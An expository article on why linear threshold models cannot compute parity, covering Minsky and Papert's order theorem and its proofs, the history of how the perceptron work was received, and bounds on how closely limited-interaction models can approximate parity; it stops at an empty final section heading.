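# Why parity is hard for linear models: the Minsky–Papert theorem and its extensions to limited interactions

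## Parity, linear models and three meanings of failure

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Flipping any single bit changes the parity to 0. Engineers use this to catch transmission errors. The sender appends a bit that makes the number of ones even, so if a single bit is corrupted, the number becomes odd.

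Anyone who can count can compute parity, and a machine can do it with one bit of memory by reading the string from left to right. Yet a very common family of models, those that decide by adding up separate pieces of evidence, fails on parity. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT proved that a weighted vote of partial tests can get parity right on every string only if at least one of the tests depends on every bit. Parity has been a standard test problem ever since. For example, *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a comparison of what two types of neural network tend to learn, builds all of its test features from noisy parities, which give the wrong label with a fixed probability. Researchers use parity because it is simple, provably hard to learn and easy to make more or less complex.

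### Bits, XOR and two encodings

Parity of two bits is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". It is true when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Researchers write bits either as 0 and 1 or as +1 and −1. The encoding here follows O'Donnell (2014), *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the standard textbook on the subject, which maps 0 to +1 and 1 to −1.

| x₁ (0/1) | x₂ (0/1) | XOR (0/1) | x₁ (±1) | x₂ (±1) | XOR (±1) |
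|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

This encoding turns "true" into −1, which makes XOR the product x₁x₂, as the last column shows. For any number of bits, each 1 in the string contributes a factor of −1, so the product of the encoded bits is −1 exactly when the number of ones is odd. With the opposite encoding, parity is still the product, up to sign.

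How often a model is right depends on the distribution of input strings. Unless a result specifies otherwise, that distribution is uniform, meaning all 2ⁿ strings of n bits are equally likely. Half of these strings have odd parity, so "chance" for parity means 50% accuracy, which a constant guess achieves.

### Linear models and the perceptron

A linear model outputs a real number, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant: w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A linear threshold function outputs "yes" if such a sum exceeds some threshold and "no" otherwise. If bits are written as 0 and 1, the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 computes AND, and x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 computes OR. The four possible inputs are the corners of a square in the plane, and a linear threshold function corresponds to a straight line with the "yes" corners on one side and the "no" corners on the other. The course chapter *The XOR Problem* counts 14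 of the 16 yes/no functions of two bits that a line can separate. The two exceptions are XOR and its negation, whose "yes" corners are diagonally opposite each other.

The question of what such functions can compute came out of work on a particular machine. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine" in which a retina of on/off sensory points feeds a layer of association units through random connections. An association unit fires when its excitatory inputs exceed its inhibitory ones by at least a threshold amount, and the firing units drive the responses. Reinforcement changes the strength of the association units' signals, so that a stimulus becomes more likely to evoke the same response the next time, but it doesn't change the random wiring from the retina. In present-day terms, learning adjusts a linear threshold function of a fixed set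 of features.

By the mid-1960s researchers had a convergence theorem for this kind of machine: if some setting of the weights gives the right answers, the training procedure will eventually find one. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, pointed out that the theorem covers any discrimination within the machine's "potential ability" but doesn't establish what that ability is, and they could find nothing about it in the large perceptron literature. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) defined a perceptron as a device with a given set of partial tests and a free choice of weights and threshold, and called everything it can compute as the weights and threshold vary its "repertoire". Their criticism was harsher in this book. They called it vacuous to cite the convergence theorem as reassurance, because a machine with finitely many settings could also find a correct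 one by trying them all; the important measure is how much faster it learns than by exhaustive search. They also warned that some functions are in the repertoire only with weights of absurdly different sizes. They had a practical motive too, since perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and, by Minsky and Papert's account, the machines usually did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the tasks got harder.

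These results were not a proof against neural networks in general, though people have often taken them for one. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes the XOR result as a real limit on what single-layer perceptrons can represent, and does not take it to imply that multilayer networks are impossible.

### Interactions and the expansion into products

A linear model lets each input contribute on its own: changing x₁ shifts the output by the same amount whatever x₂ is. An interaction is a departure from this. A term is an interaction of order k if it depends jointly on k inputs and no sum of terms on fewer inputs can replace it. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, define the interaction order of a whole function accordingly, as the smallest d for which the function is a sum of pieces that each depend on at most d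 variables. With bits as 0 and 1, XOR is

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and its order is 2. The last term corrects the sum on the row where both bits are 1, which would otherwise come out as 2. Parity of three bits is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

and each further bit adds another layer of corrections, with a top coefficient that doubles in size every time.

Rommens and colleagues argue that interaction is a property relative to the original variables, so re-encoding the inputs does not remove it. For example, packing the two bits into the single number z = x₁ + 2x₂, which runs from 0 to 3, makes XOR a function of one variable that equals 1 if z is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. The joint dependence on the two bits is still there, hidden inside the function of z. Rommens and colleagues also use parity to separate interaction order from complexity in the sense of description length, since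 "return the parity of the inputs" is a very short rule that couples every input at once.

The formulas above are instances of a general fact. Every function of n bits, whether its values are yes/no or arbitrary real numbers, is a weighted sum of products of bits, and there is only one way to choose the weights. There are 2ⁿ products, one for each subset of the bits, and the product for the empty subset is the constant 1. O'Donnell proves this for the ±1 encoding, where it goes by the name of Fourier expansion. Minsky and Papert had the 0/1 version in their 1967 paper. A product of 0/1 bits equals 1 exactly when all of those bits are 1, and they called such a test a mask. For two bits the expansions of XOR and AND are:

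| Function | Bits as 0/1 | Bits as ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| AND | x₁x₂ | ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂ |

The number of terms depends heavily on the encoding. AND has fewer terms than XOR when bits are written as 0/1, but more when they are written as ±1. The number of variables in the largest product, called the interaction order, does not depend on the encoding, and it is 2 for both functions.

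As a real-valued function, AND contains an interaction between its two bits, but a perceptron can still compute it by thresholding a plain sum, because x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 exactly when both bits are 1. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two bits computes XOR. Minsky and Papert's measure, which they called order, takes the threshold into account. The order of a function is the smallest k such that the function is a threshold of a weighted sum of tests, each depending on at most k bits. AND has order 1 and XOR has order 2. A function can therefore have a high interaction order but a low order in Minsky and Papert's sense, and much confusion about "linear" models comes from conflating the two.

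In the ±1 encoding, any two distinct products of bits are also uncorrelated on uniform inputs, a property that much of the later theory relies on. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂x₃ gives x₁x₃, because x₂² = 1, and x₁x₃ is +1 as often as −1. (Products of 0/1 bits lack this property, since x₁ and x₁x₂, for instance, tend to be 1 together.) Least-squares approximation is very easy with the ±1 products, because the best approximation that uses only certain products is the function's expansion with only those terms kept. The share of variance it explains is the sum of its squared coefficients divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients in the expansion, leaving the constant out of both sums.

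O'Donnell expands the majority vote of three bits as ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The three single-bit terms account for three quarters of the variance, so a linear model does fairly well. Parity has only one term, the product of all the bits, so a linear model captures none of its variance.

### What it means to fail on parity

"Linear models cannot do parity" can mean at least three things, some stronger than others. The first is that no choice of weights matches parity on every input. The second is that the model's real-valued prediction explains none of the variance in parity (R² = 0), so it does no better than always predicting the average. The third is that the accuracy of the model's yes/no answers, meaning the share of inputs they get right, is no better than chance.

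XOR is small enough to check all three by hand. An exact match is impossible because the four rows of the table impose contradictory constraints on the two weights and the threshold. The explained variance is zero. A worked exercise, *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, fits an ordinary linear regression to the four rows and gets weights of 0 and a constant of 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 everywhere. But the claim about accuracy is false. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which is OR, agrees with XOR on three of the four rows, failing only when both bits are 1. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) treats XOR as an approximation problem, and one of its simple candidate formulas also gets three rows right and gives one false positive.

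A linear model can have an R² of zero on XOR and still classify 75% of inputs correctly, because R² is computed on the weighted sum and accuracy is computed after the sum is thresholded. The threshold is a nonlinear step. The weighted sum has no x₁x₂ term, but thresholding it can give OR, which in ±1 bits is −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂. XOR in this encoding is x₁x₂, so the coefficient of ½ on that term is the average product of OR and XOR. This average equals the share of inputs on which the two functions agree minus the share on which they disagree, or 75% − 25%.

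The best linear fit to AND has an R² of only 2/3, so the linear model is inaccurate as a real-valued predictor, but a linear threshold function classifies every row of the truth table correctly.

A training procedure can also fall short of the best accuracy its model allows. *Multithreshold Entropy Linear Classifier* (2014) reports a small experiment on 100 points drawn from four clusters, arranged like the four rows of XOR. A perceptron and a linear support vector machine, another method for fitting a separating line, reached at most 50% accuracy. If the clusters are reasonably tight and of similar size, a line that cuts off one of them would score about 75%, so the low figure probably reflects how these methods choose their weights more than any limit on lines. Least squares has the same problem, because its fitted value is 0.5 on every row of XOR and no threshold can separate the rows.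 The paper's proposed classifier applies two thresholds to a single weighted sum, and it scored almost 100%. Two thresholds are enough for XOR because x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 exactly when XOR is true.

Of the three claims, chance accuracy is the strongest, provided it holds for every choice of weights and threshold. It rules out an exact match and also forces R² to zero. This is because a weighted sum can be built from its threshold functions, one for each possible cutoff, and if none of them agrees with parity more than half the time, the sum cannot correlate with parity. Zero R² does not imply chance accuracy, as XOR shows. With more than two bits, how far above chance a threshold can get depends on how large the model's interactions may be, and must be calculated separately.

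All three claims are about what a model can represent with the best possible weights. Learning those weights from examples is a different problem. The networks with one hidden layer in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) can express parity, but it is hard to train them to compute it with gradient methods. Other methods can easily learn an unknown parity when the labels have no noise. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that solving the resulting system recovers the relevant bits in polynomial time.

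## The Minsky–Papert proof that parity needs a test of every input

Minsky and Papert proved their parity theorem in the 1967 paper and used the same method in much of the 1969 book. After a few definitions, the proof takes about a page. The hardest fact it uses is that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots.

### Support, masks and order

The inputs are a set R of n points, which Minsky and Papert think of as a retina. A figure X is the set of points that are on, so the number of ones in the input is |X|. A test is any yes/no function of the figure. Its support is the smallest set of points S such that, for every figure X, the test gives the same answer on X as on the part of X inside S. For example, the test "point 1 is on and point 3 is off" has the support {1, 3}, however many other points the retina contains.

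The mask of a set A is the product of its 0/1 bits, and its support is A itself. The order of a function is the smallest k for which some vote computes the function using only tests with supports of at most k points. The definition doesn't limit the number of tests or what a test does with its k points. A lower bound on the order is therefore a strong statement, but it is awkward to prove because there are 2^(2^k) different tests on k points, or 256 for three points and 65,536 for four.

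Any test on k points is a weighted sum of masks on those points. Each pattern that the test accepts corresponds to a product, with a factor x for every point that is on and a factor 1 − x for every point that is off. An input matches at most one pattern, so the products add up to the test, and multiplying them out leaves only masks. The test in the example becomes x₁(1 − x₃) = x₁ − x₁x₃. Replacing every test in a vote with its masks never enlarges a support, so a function of order k is always a vote of masks of size k or less. To show that parity has order n, it is therefore enough to rule out votes of masks smaller than n.

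### XOR by inequalities and by averaging

For two bits, the claim is that XOR is not of order 1. Suppose it were, with weight α on x₁, weight β on x₂ and a "yes" whenever αx₁ + βx₂ > θ. The four rows of the truth table then impose four conditions:

- input 00: 0 ≤ θ
- input 10: α > θ
- input 01: β > θ
- input 11: α + β ≤ θ

Adding the conditions for 10 and 01 gives α + β > 2θ. Adding those for 00 and 11 gives α + β ≤ 2θ, which is a contradiction. (The 1967 paper does this for the negation of XOR, where all the inequalities point the other way.)

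Minsky and Papert remarked that arguments of this sort are hard to extend to many variables, so they gave another proof that looks more roundabout but does generalize. XOR does not change when its two inputs are swapped. So if αx₁ + βx₂ > θ computes XOR, then βx₁ + αx₂ > θ does too, and so does the average of the two weighted sums with the same threshold. That average is γ(x₁ + x₂), where γ = (α + β)/2, and it equals γ|X|, where |X| is the number of ones. As |X| goes from 0 to 1 to 2, γ|X| − θ must be at most zero, then positive, then at most zero again. This is impossible because γ|X| − θ is a linear function of |X|, so it cannot rise and then fall.

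### The proof for n bits

The averaging step works for any function with a symmetry, a generalization Minsky and Papert called the group invariance theorem. Let G be a group of rearrangements of the points, for instance all n! of them. Suppose that a vote of some collection of tests computes a function ψ, and that no rearrangement in G changes the value of ψ. Suppose also that every rearrangement in G turns each test in the collection into a test in the collection. Then some vote of these tests computes ψ and gives equal weight to any two tests when a rearrangement in G turns one into the other.

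To prove it, we absorb the threshold into the weighted vote as a constant, so that "yes" means a positive vote. If ψ is true of a figure X, it is also true of every rearranged copy of X, so the vote on each copy is positive, and so is the total over all the copies. Applying a test to a rearranged figure is the same as applying a rearranged test to the original figure, so this total is itself a weighted vote of the same tests on X. Each test's new weight is the sum of the old weights of all the tests it can turn into, so two tests that can turn into each other have the same weight. If ψ is false of X, the vote on each copy is zero or negative, and so is the total.

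Parity depends only on how many points are on, so no rearrangement of the points changes it, and G can be the group of all rearrangements. Some rearrangement turns one mask into another exactly when the two have the same size. Suppose a vote of masks of size at most K computes parity. Then, by the theorem, some vote computes parity using the same weight for all masks of the same size, with α₀ for the constant, α₁ for each mask of size 1, and so on up to α_K.

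What such a vote adds up to depends only on how many masks of each size equal 1. A mask equals 1 when its set lies inside X, so the number of size-j masks that do is the number of j-point subsets of X. Writing m for |X|, this is the binomial coefficient "m choose j",

C(m, j) = m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1) / j!

which is a polynomial of degree j in m. The whole vote is therefore

P(m) = α₀ + α₁C(m, 1) + α₂C(m, 2) + … + α_K C(m, K)

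and this is a polynomial in a single variable, of degree at most K. A function on 2ⁿ strings has become a curve through n + 1 points.

To compute parity, P must satisfy P(0) ≤ 0, P(1) > 0, P(2) ≤ 0 and so on up to P(n). P may equal zero at even counts, but subtracting a small enough constant makes those values negative and keeps the values at odd counts positive. The polynomial then changes sign n times between 0 and n, so it has at least n roots and its degree is at least n. Therefore K must be at least n. K = n is enough because the expansion of parity into products of 0/1 bits uses no mask bigger than n, so the order of parity is exactly n.

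Any test that depends on only some of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of masks over those inputs, so the result extends from masks to tests of every kind. A linear model that computes parity must therefore include at least one test that depends on every input. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had a retina of 400 points and at most 40 connections into each association unit, so no setting of its weights computes the parity of all 400 points.

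For n = 3 all of this fits in a small table, with the weights 1, −2 and 4 from the exact expansion.

| Ones in the input (m) | Size-1 masks equal to 1 | Size-2 masks equal to 1 | Size-3 masks equal to 1 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 |

Without the mask of size 3, P(m) is a parabola at best. Every parabola satisfies the identity

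P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0) = 0

as substituting α₀ + α₁m + α₂m(m − 1)/2 confirms. But for parity P(3) and P(1) are positive while P(2) and P(0) are zero or negative, so the left side would have to be greater than zero. The parabola 2m − m² is positive at m = 1 and nowhere else among the four counts, so it gets seven of the eight strings right and fails only on 111. The theorem is about exact agreement and does not limit how often a vote of small tests can be right.

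### Every mask, with weights that double

Minsky and Papert also showed that a vote that uses only masks must include every mask to compute parity. Suppose the mask of some nonempty set A is missing, and consider only figures that lie inside A. On those figures, every mask that reaches outside A is 0, and the remaining masks belong to proper subsets of A. The vote would then compute the parity of |A| bits using only masks of fewer than |A| bits, which is impossible by the theorem. For 20 bits, the vote therefore needs 1,048,575 masks, not counting the constant.

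The other concerns the size of the weights. Suppose the vote has a safety margin, so that it comes out above 2 for odd counts and below 0 for even ones, and average the weights over masks of the same size as before. Differences of P then give the weights directly:

- α₁ = P(1) − P(0) > 2
- α₂ = P(2) − 2P(1) + P(0) < −4
- α₃ = P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0) > 8

In general, the weight on masks of size M + 1 is larger than 2^(M+1) in absolute value, and its sign alternates as the size increases. The bound cannot be improved, since doubling the exact expansion gives the weights 2, −4 and 8 and the outputs 2 and 0, which is right at the limit. These weights are averages over masks of the same size, so a vote that weights those masks unequally must give some of them even larger weights.

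Minsky and Papert called the effect on learning machines "practically fatal". A machine that builds up its weights in fixed steps would need at least 2ⁿ presentations of the all-ones figure to reach the largest weight. Storing 2ⁿ weights of n bits each would also take n·2ⁿ bits of memory, twice as much as a list of all the strings with even parity.

Both results are about masks, though people sometimes quote them as if they were about parity itself. In the ±1 encoding, parity is a single product with a weight of 1, so neither the number of terms nor the weights grow with n. But any choice of tests must include one that depends on all n bits, as this product does. Minsky and Papert noted, as a special case, that a vote with the parity of every proper subset of the input available as a test still cannot compute the parity of the whole input.

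### Functions of low order

The order of any function that depends only on the number of ones equals the number of times its answer changes as the count goes from 0 to n. The argument above shows that the order is at least this number, and a polynomial with one root in each gap where the answer changes shows that it is no larger. Majority, for example, has order 1 because its answer changes once, while parity has the highest possible order, n, because its answer changes at every step.

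"Exactly M ones" changes twice, provided M is neither 0 nor n, and has order 2. Minsky and Papert's vote gives each single point the weight 2M − 1 and each pair of points the weight −2. On a figure with m ones the total is

(2M − 1)m − m(m − 1) = M² − (m − M)²

which reaches M² only when m = M. The formula does not involve n, so the same weights work on a retina of any size. It is a little surprising that a vote over pairs can pick out the figures with exactly 500 points on a retina of a million, and yet cannot tell odd from even on a retina of three.

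Several geometric properties also have low order. A figure is convex if the midpoint between any two of its points is also in the figure, so one can test every pair of points and reject the figure if both points are in it but their midpoint is not. Each test depends on three points, so convexity has order at most 3. (Minsky and Papert presumed that order 2 was not enough, but did not prove it.) Recognizing a complete circle takes order at most 4, because three points determine a circle and a fourth can be checked against it. Symmetry about a fixed axis has order 2, but symmetry about an unspecified line almost certainly has no bounded order.

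Minsky and Papert warned against reading too much into these constructions, writing, "Low-order recognition has often the character of a 'trick'." The number of tests can be very large, the thresholds leave no room for noise, and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can make the method fail.

### Connectedness

Most of the 1967 paper leads up to a result about connected figures, in which a path through adjacent squares joins any two points. No single k is enough to test connectedness on every retina. The proof uses what Minsky and Papert called the one-in-a-box theorem. It states that, for r separate boxes of 4r² points each, the question of whether a figure has at least one point in every box has order at least r.

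The proof averages again, this time only over rearrangements that keep each point in its own box. A vote of masks of size at most K becomes a polynomial of degree at most K in r variables, the numbers of points x₁, …, x_r that are on in each box, and it must be positive exactly when none of them is zero. Polynomials in several variables do not have a simple count of sign changes, so the proof sends a curve through them by setting

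xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))²

and letting t run through 0, 1, 2, …, 2r. When t is odd, one of the boxes is empty. When t is even, none is. The substitution turns the vote into a polynomial in t of degree at most 2K, and this polynomial changes sign 2r times, so K is at least r. The boxes need 4r² points because the squares can get nearly that large.

Testing connectedness includes this problem as a special case. In an array of 2r + 1 long rows of squares, with every odd row filled and the r even rows left free, the figure is connected exactly when each even row has at least one filled square to join the rows on either side. The order of connectedness on this array is therefore at least r, so it grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares. A note added in proof improved this bound to the square root.

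A small example in the paper shows the failure. It has three free rows of four squares each and allows only masks of size 1 and 2. After averaging, the vote depends on only three numbers: how many free squares are filled, how many pairs of filled squares share a row, and how many pairs lie in different rows. These numbers are 6, 6 and 9 whether the rows contain 4, 1 and 1 filled squares or 3, 3 and 0. The vote is therefore the same in both cases, even though the figure is connected in the first and disconnected in the second.

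The same conclusion also follows from parity. David Huffman suggested a network of switches that is connected exactly when an even number of them are on. A vote that computed connectedness would therefore also compute the parity of the switches, so its order would have to be at least the number of switches. But the network grows exponentially with that number, so this argument shows only that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the retina.

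### Combining easy functions with AND and OR

The XOR of two functions of low order also has low order. Multiplying the two votes together gives a quantity whose sign shows whether the functions agree, so the order of the XOR is at most the sum of the two orders. Combining the functions with AND or OR can produce a function of much higher order, even though these operations look simpler than XOR.

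Minsky and Papert's example uses three separate sets of points, A, B and C, of equal size. The statements "more points are on in A than in C" and "more points are on in B than in C" each have order 1, but the order of their AND grows without limit as the sets grow. More generally, for any N there are two functions of order 1 whose AND and OR both have order greater than N. Minsky and Papert called this the AND/OR theorem.

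Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, pointed out a gap in the proof. The original argument produces one pair of functions whose AND has unbounded order and, by similar reasoning, a pair whose OR does, but it does not seem to guarantee that they are the same pair. Bruce and Easdown repaired the proof with a simpler construction, in which they divide the points into blocks of equal size and let each function be a majority vote within its own block. With two blocks, both the AND and the OR of the majorities have unbounded order. Their theorem covers any number of blocks. For any N, whichever way one joins the majorities, adding one at a time with an AND or an OR, the result has an order greater than N once the blocks are large enough. This confirms the theorem as Minsky and Papert stated it and proves a stronger form than they had claimed.

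XOR is the mildest example of the effect. It is the OR of "only x₁ is on" and "only x₂ is on", which each have order 1, but XOR has order 2.

### Networks, loops and arithmetic modulo 2

The parity theorem bounds the width of the tests in a single weighted vote but not their complexity, and a few very simple wide tests are enough to compute parity. Near the end of the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert considered machines of a type built by the Italian researcher Augusto Gamba, in which each test is itself a linear threshold function of the input. They observed that such a machine, which would now be called a network with one hidden layer, computes parity "neatly".

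The construction uses n hidden units, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Each adds up all the inputs with weight 1, and unit j fires if the sum is greater than j. If m inputs are on, only units 0 to m − 1 fire. The output unit weights the hidden units +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, so its total is 1 − 1 + 1 − … with m terms, which is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. For three bits, the hidden units are "at least one", "at least two" and "all three", with weights +1, −1 and +1.

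This is consistent with the theorem because every hidden unit depends on every input. For twenty bits, the network needs only 20 hidden units with weights of ±1, while the exact expansion in masks needs a million masks with weights of up to about half a million. The same construction works for any function f of the number of ones, with f(0) as the starting value and f(j + 1) − f(j) as the weight of unit j. This kind of network can also compute the example behind the AND/OR theorem, using one hidden unit for each comparison and an output unit that is on only when both hold.

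Reading the input in sequence takes even fewer resources, and Minsky and Papert contrasted their "worst possible" result for votes on parity with this "best possible" one for serial machines. They also gave a serial procedure that needs little memory to decide connectedness, which no vote of fixed order can do. The procedure scans the retina point by point and traces the boundary whenever it meets a new edge of the figure. It has to store only two positions, which takes little more than 2 log₂|R| bits, or about 40 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 squares.

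The theorem also depends on ordinary arithmetic, because its proof needs numbers that are positive or negative. Vilfan's 1972 MIT doctoral thesis, *The Complexity of Finite Functions*, studied perceptrons that compute their sums in a finite number system, where totals wrap around. If 1 + 1 = 0, parity is simply x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, and its order is 1. The connectedness result can then no longer be derived from parity. Vilfan proved that connectedness still has no bounded order in these systems, using much simpler arguments than Minsky and Papert had needed. So connectedness cannot be hard just because parity is. Finite arithmetic can also make a problem harder. The test for whether a figure has a given Euler number (the number of its pieces minus the number of its holes) has bounded order with ordinary numbers but not in Vilfan's finite systems.

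### How people read the book

Part of the later quarrel was over the meaning of "perceptron". Rosenblatt (1962) had introduced the word as a generic name for many kinds of theoretical nerve nets and was already complaining that people took it for a specific piece of hardware. Minsky and Papert used it for a single vote over a fixed set of tests, and most of their theorems apply only if the tests are narrow. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert treated the simple perceptron as a finished design, while researchers had taken it as a temporary starting point. He also questioned the choice of problems. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an even number of dots, so failing at parity does little to refute a model of human perception. Block had a point about perception, but it doesn't affect the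 mathematics, and the limits still mattered to anyone who wanted to use perceptrons as general-purpose machines.

Researchers at the time knew that a hidden layer could compute XOR, and so did Minsky and Papert, as their own formula for parity shows. But in their 1967 paper they called it misleading to conclude from this formula that two-layer machines escape the other limitations, and they were "quite certain" that the deeper geometric properties would stay out of reach. For connectedness, they conjectured that the number of hidden units would have to approach the number of closed curves one can draw on the retina. They had no proof, and they admitted that they did not understand these machines very well and that their usual averaging method did not carry over to the hidden layer.

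In the closing chapter of their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert call it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their intuitive judgement that the extension to many layers is sterile. They went further in a 1971 report for the agencies that paid for their laboratory, writing that Gamba's type of machine "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". Their own formula from four years earlier shows that this is false for parity. It is therefore wrong to say that they believed multilayer networks could not compute XOR, though it is fair to say that they discouraged work on such networks on the basis of an intuition.

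The book probably made a decline in perceptron research that was already under way look like a settled verdict. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, recalls first reading it as the book that, in the popular account, "supposedly extinguished perceptron research with brilliant mathematics", and the "supposedly" seems right. By 1969 several of the main groups had already left the field. The perceptron project at Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding in 1966, and Rosenblatt was having trouble raising money for large machines well before the book appeared. Nobody had a good way to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

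Papert (1988) gave his own account in *One AI or Many?*, when neural networks had come back into fashion. He told the history as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are huntsmen who are sent to kill Snow White but bring back a pig's heart. Readers took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, he wrote, but it had shown only that networks with one layer have serious limitations. He admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to a wish to stop money and effort going into what he still considered misleading applications. But he said the main motivation was a more general wish to know which tasks suit a given kind of machine and why. By his count, more than half of the book is about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

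Papert's example was a small network from the 1980s that learned XOR in 2,232 training repetitions. Enthusiasts could point out that it learned something no one-layer network can represent, and sceptics that it learned extremely slowly. Papert thought both were judging the machine when they should have been asking why the task takes so much training. That is a good question, and researchers today use parity to ask something similar. His forecast was less successful. He and Minsky warned that the new networks had only been shown to work on toy problems and would scale very badly, but the most capable AI systems now are enormous multilayer networks.

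Minsky continued to describe the result in broad terms. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he said that the kind of networks people were interested in could not learn to count the objects in a picture, and that a machine needs internal loops to count. This is too strong as a general claim about machines without loops, because the n hidden units of the parity network count n points without a loop. A loop lets a single machine of fixed size handle inputs of any length.

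## How closely models with limited interactions can approximate parity

The Minsky–Papert theorem rules out exact agreement with parity, but a model that errs on one string in a billion would be good enough for most purposes. How close a model can get depends on how closeness is measured. If each piece of the model leaves out at least one bit, its real-valued output explains none of the variance in parity, but thresholding that output can still give a very accurate classifier.

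### Real-valued predictions

With bits written as ±1, parity is the product χ = x₁x₂…xₙ. If a function g ignores bit i, the average of gχ over all strings is zero, no matter how g depends on the other n − 1 bits. This is because flipping bit i leaves g unchanged but reverses the sign of χ, so the values of gχ at the original and flipped strings cancel.

Now let F be a sum of such functions, each of which ignores at least one bit, though not necessarily the same one. The average of Fχ is a sum of zeros, so the mean squared error of F as a prediction of parity is

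average of (χ − F)² = 1 + average of F²

which is smallest when F is 0 everywhere. Zero is also the average of parity on uniform inputs, so the best R² is exactly 0, and any other F does worse than the constant. This covers far more than linear models. One could train 100 neural networks, each on a different 99 of 100 bits, and no sum of their outputs would explain any of the variance in the parity of all 100.

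For three bits, the largest model of this kind has a constant, three single-bit terms and three pairwise terms. That is enough to express any sum of three lookup tables, one for each pair of bits. It has seven weights and there are only eight strings, so one might expect it to fit nearly everything. It does fit nearly every function, but the one direction it misses is parity. One can also choose the weights to match parity exactly on seven of the strings:

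F = 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

This is χ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) multiplied out, with the triple products cancelling. The added term is 8 on the string 111 and 0 on all the others, so F matches parity on seven strings but gives 7 instead of −1 on 111. Its mean squared error is 64/8 = 8, against 1 for a constant prediction of zero. A model fitted to those seven strings would therefore match them exactly, but its prediction on the eighth would have the wrong sign and be off by 8.

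If the target is the parity of s particular bits out of n, a function that ignores at least one of those s bits has zero correlation with the target, no matter how it uses the other bits, including the n − s irrelevant ones.

Changing the loss function does not help either. Logistic regression and support vector machines minimize the average of a convex function ℓ(χF), where χF is positive when the output has the right sign. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, and the average of χF is zero, so the average loss is never below ℓ(0), which the constant F = 0 achieves. This helps explain why the linear support vector machine mentioned earlier did no better than chance on XOR-shaped data.

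The argument does depend on the pieces being added and nothing else being done to the sum. Squaring x₁ + x₂ gives 2 + 2x₁x₂, which determines XOR. Division works too. With bits as 0 and 1,

XOR = (x₁ − x₂) / (1 − 2x₂)

on all four rows, so a ratio of two linear models computes exactly what no single linear model can. Kothari, Kovacs-Deak and colleagues (2026), in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, note that for an even number of bits n, a ratio of two polynomials of degree n/2 is enough for parity, while a threshold of a single polynomial needs degree n.

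### What thresholding changes

The sign of the earlier three-bit function F matches parity on seven of the eight strings, an accuracy of 87.5%, although F itself has no correlation with parity. The correlation is zero because the seven correct outputs have size 1 and the wrong one has size 7, so their contributions cancel. Unlike squared error, accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the mistake.

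The same balance holds for any polynomial in which no term involves all n bits. Its absolute values on the strings where it has the right sign add up to the same total as those on the strings where it has the wrong sign. A polynomial that has the right sign on nearly all strings must therefore have much larger absolute values, on average, on the few it gets wrong.

How few can they be? Aspnes, Beigel, Furst and Rudich answered this for degree-k threshold functions, which output the sign of a polynomial whose terms each multiply at most k bits. As Ben-Eliezer, Lovett and Yadin (2009), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions*, state the result, every such function disagrees with parity on at least this share of the 2ⁿ strings:

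[C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, a)] / 2ⁿ, where a = ⌊(n − k − 1)/2⌋

Since k-bit tests expand into such terms, the bound applies to a threshold on any sum of them.

The pairing argument gives a short proof. Suppose a polynomial p of degree k has the same sign as parity except on a set E of strings. (If p is zero somewhere, a tiny change to its constant term makes it nonzero everywhere without changing any answer.) We want a second polynomial q, of degree at most a, that is zero on every string in E. It has C(n, 0) + … + C(n, a) coefficients, and each string in E gives one linear equation in them. If E had fewer strings than q has coefficients, some q that is not zero everywhere would satisfy all the equations.

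The polynomial q²p is zero on E. On every other string it is either zero or has the sign of parity, and it is nonzero on at least one of them, so its correlation with parity is positive. But each term of q²p involves at most 2a + k ≤ n − 1 bits, so the correlation must be zero. This contradiction shows that E has at least C(n, 0) + … + C(n, a) strings.

### The best threshold function for 100 bits

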